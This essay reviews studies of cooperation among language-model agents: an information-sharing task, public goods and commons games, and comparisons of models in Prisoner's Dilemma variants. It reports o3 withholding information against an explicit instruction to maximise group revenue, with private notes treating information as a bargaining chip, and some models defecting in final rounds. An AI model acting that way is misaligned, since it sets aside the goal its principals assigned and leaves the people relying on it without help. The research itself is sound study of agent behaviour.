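Many tasks people might give to groups of agents, such as answering a colleague's question or forwarding a document, involve no sacrifice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied this case with ten copies of a model working for 20 rounds. The agents held 100 pieces of information among them, and a public directory listed who had what. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked for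 free, and a sender kept its own copy. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted and nothing for helping. The prompt told all agents to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate.

The best plan is to request every missing piece, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A request takes effect by the next round, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, for a total of about 200. A scripted version of the plan completed 204 tasks, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

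They then automated one half of the exchange to separate willingness to help from skill. In one version, the system sent all the requests, so the models mainly had to decide whether to share. In another, it answered all requests truthfully, so the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Normal version | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Answers automated (tests skill) |
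|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal version, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting. When answers were guaranteed, o3 was nearly perfect at those steps, but it often didn't share. In its private notes, o3 described information as a bargaining chip and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. About 39% of its notes contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Such notes may not reveal a model's real reasons, but these are consistent with o3's behavior.

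The separation works less well for o3-mini. Automating its requests lowered performance from 50% to 17%, when it should have improved performance or at least done no harm. In the normal version, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests. The automated system sent requests for every agent in every round, so the agents may have handled the volume poorly, or they may have been less likely to answer requests outside an exchange they had started. In either case, the 17% is poor evidence that o3-mini withheld help in the normal version.

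Yadav and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. One was a protocol that spelled out the three steps of the best plan, and the other was a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information an agent shared. The percentages below are calculated from the reported changes in completed tasks.

| Model | Normal version | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% |
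| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% |

The researchers interpret the protocol as a way to fix lack of skill and the bonus as a way to fix unwillingness. This interpretation fits o3, which gained more from the bonus, but not GPT-5-mini, which gained more from the protocol even though it had scored 95% on skill and 19% on sharing. The protocol also told agents to send information when asked, so it addressed both problems.

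One can dispute that this experiment shows a failure in an aligned game. Sharing leaves the sender's own revenue unchanged, so a selfish agent is indifferent to it, just as it would be to contributing to the pot when the multiplier equals the number of players. Such an agent's interests are not aligned with the recipient's, because it has no reason to help and loses nothing by withholding information.

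However, the agents were explicitly instructed to maximise the group's revenue. For an agent that follows this instruction, the game has a common reward, and sharing is strictly better than withholding. The normal version therefore tests whether a model adopts its assigned goal when its own payoff doesn't reinforce it. Several models did not adopt the goal, or did so inconsistently.

The bonus version tests aligned incentives better because sharing then benefits both the sender and the group. With the bonus, OpenAI's o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, which suggests that indifference had been part of the problem. But even with aligned incentives, it reached only half of the ceiling.

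There is little evidence that more capable models cooperate less, as the paper's title suggests. Across the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, the correlation between general capability and performance was close to zero (0.16), and a sample this small could miss even a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The comparison does show that a capable model was not necessarily helpful.

### Public goods and commons

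A refusal to help is easier to explain when the helper loses something by helping. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with no goal given in the prompt. In each round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The contributions grew by 60%, and the group's members shared them equally. If all seven agents joined the same group, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend tokens to reward or punish others, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target.

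| Model | Average contribution | Agents contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
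| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues infer that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation. But the only comparison that keeps the model fixed is between the three versions of o3-mini, and the versions that reasoned more contributed more.

Contributions are also a poor guide to welfare. o3-mini contributed more with high effort than with low effort but earned less. With high effort it earned 37 tokens a round, below the 40 that agents would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, and high-effort o3-mini punished more, relative to its rewards, than any other model. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama 3.3 70B and earned more.

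Given the payoffs, a selfish agent that doesn't expect punishment would contribute little, as o1-mini did. o3's silence in the information-sharing task is a different kind of failure, because o3 had been prompted to help and would have lost nothing by doing so.

Commons simulations are harder to interpret. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery, and report that smaller models used it up despite good intentions. Taking too much can result from a temptation to gain at the others' expense or from a mistake about how fast the resource recovers. A simpler game rules out the second cause. In *Coopshift* (2026), each of three players takes either 1 unit or a larger amount h, and earns

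uᵢ = xᵢ × (V − total taken)

where xᵢ is the amount player i takes and V is the size of the resource. Nothing carries over between rounds. With h = 1.5 and V = 5.9, three restrained players earn 2.9 each and three greedy ones earn 2.1. But a player always earns more by taking 1.5: 3.6 instead of 2.9 if both others hold back, and 2.1 instead of 1.9 if neither does. An agent that knows these payoffs and still holds back is making a real sacrifice.

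### Differences between models and versions

Models differ far more in how often they make such sacrifices than in how well they coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In coordination games, including versions of the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, scores ranged only from 62% to 85%. In dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

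Part of this range could come from differences in the partners. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once per combination, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But the gap remains when the partner's last move is the same. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. After a partner defected, the rates were 4.5% and 1%.

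Cooperation rates also changed between versions, in no consistent direction. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the rate for the larger GPT-5.4 was 48%. A developer who replaces a model with its successor may therefore get different behavior in a dilemma, even if the payoffs and the prompt stay the same. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs coordinated well in the cooking game described earlier.

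Models that otherwise look similar behave differently in the last round, because no partner can retaliate afterwards. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. In de Melo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the final round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Cooperation also collapsed in the final rounds of a three-player public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025). Averaging over a whole game hides this difference, which matters to anyone who deals with such an agent only once.

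Two language-model agents may run on the same model, which gives each some reason to expect the other to decide as it does. This rarely comes up with people. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. If an agent treats a score of q as the probability that its partner will pick the same action, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, it expects 3q from cooperating and 4 − 3q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 2/3.

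This reasoning is controversial, because defecting still earns 1 more whatever the partner has chosen. GPT-5.4 mini followed the standard argument and defected even at 100% similarity. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and then went back to defecting. The models' written reasoning mainly cited their own payoff and rarely the group's, so most of those that switched to cooperating seem to have done so because they expected to earn more.
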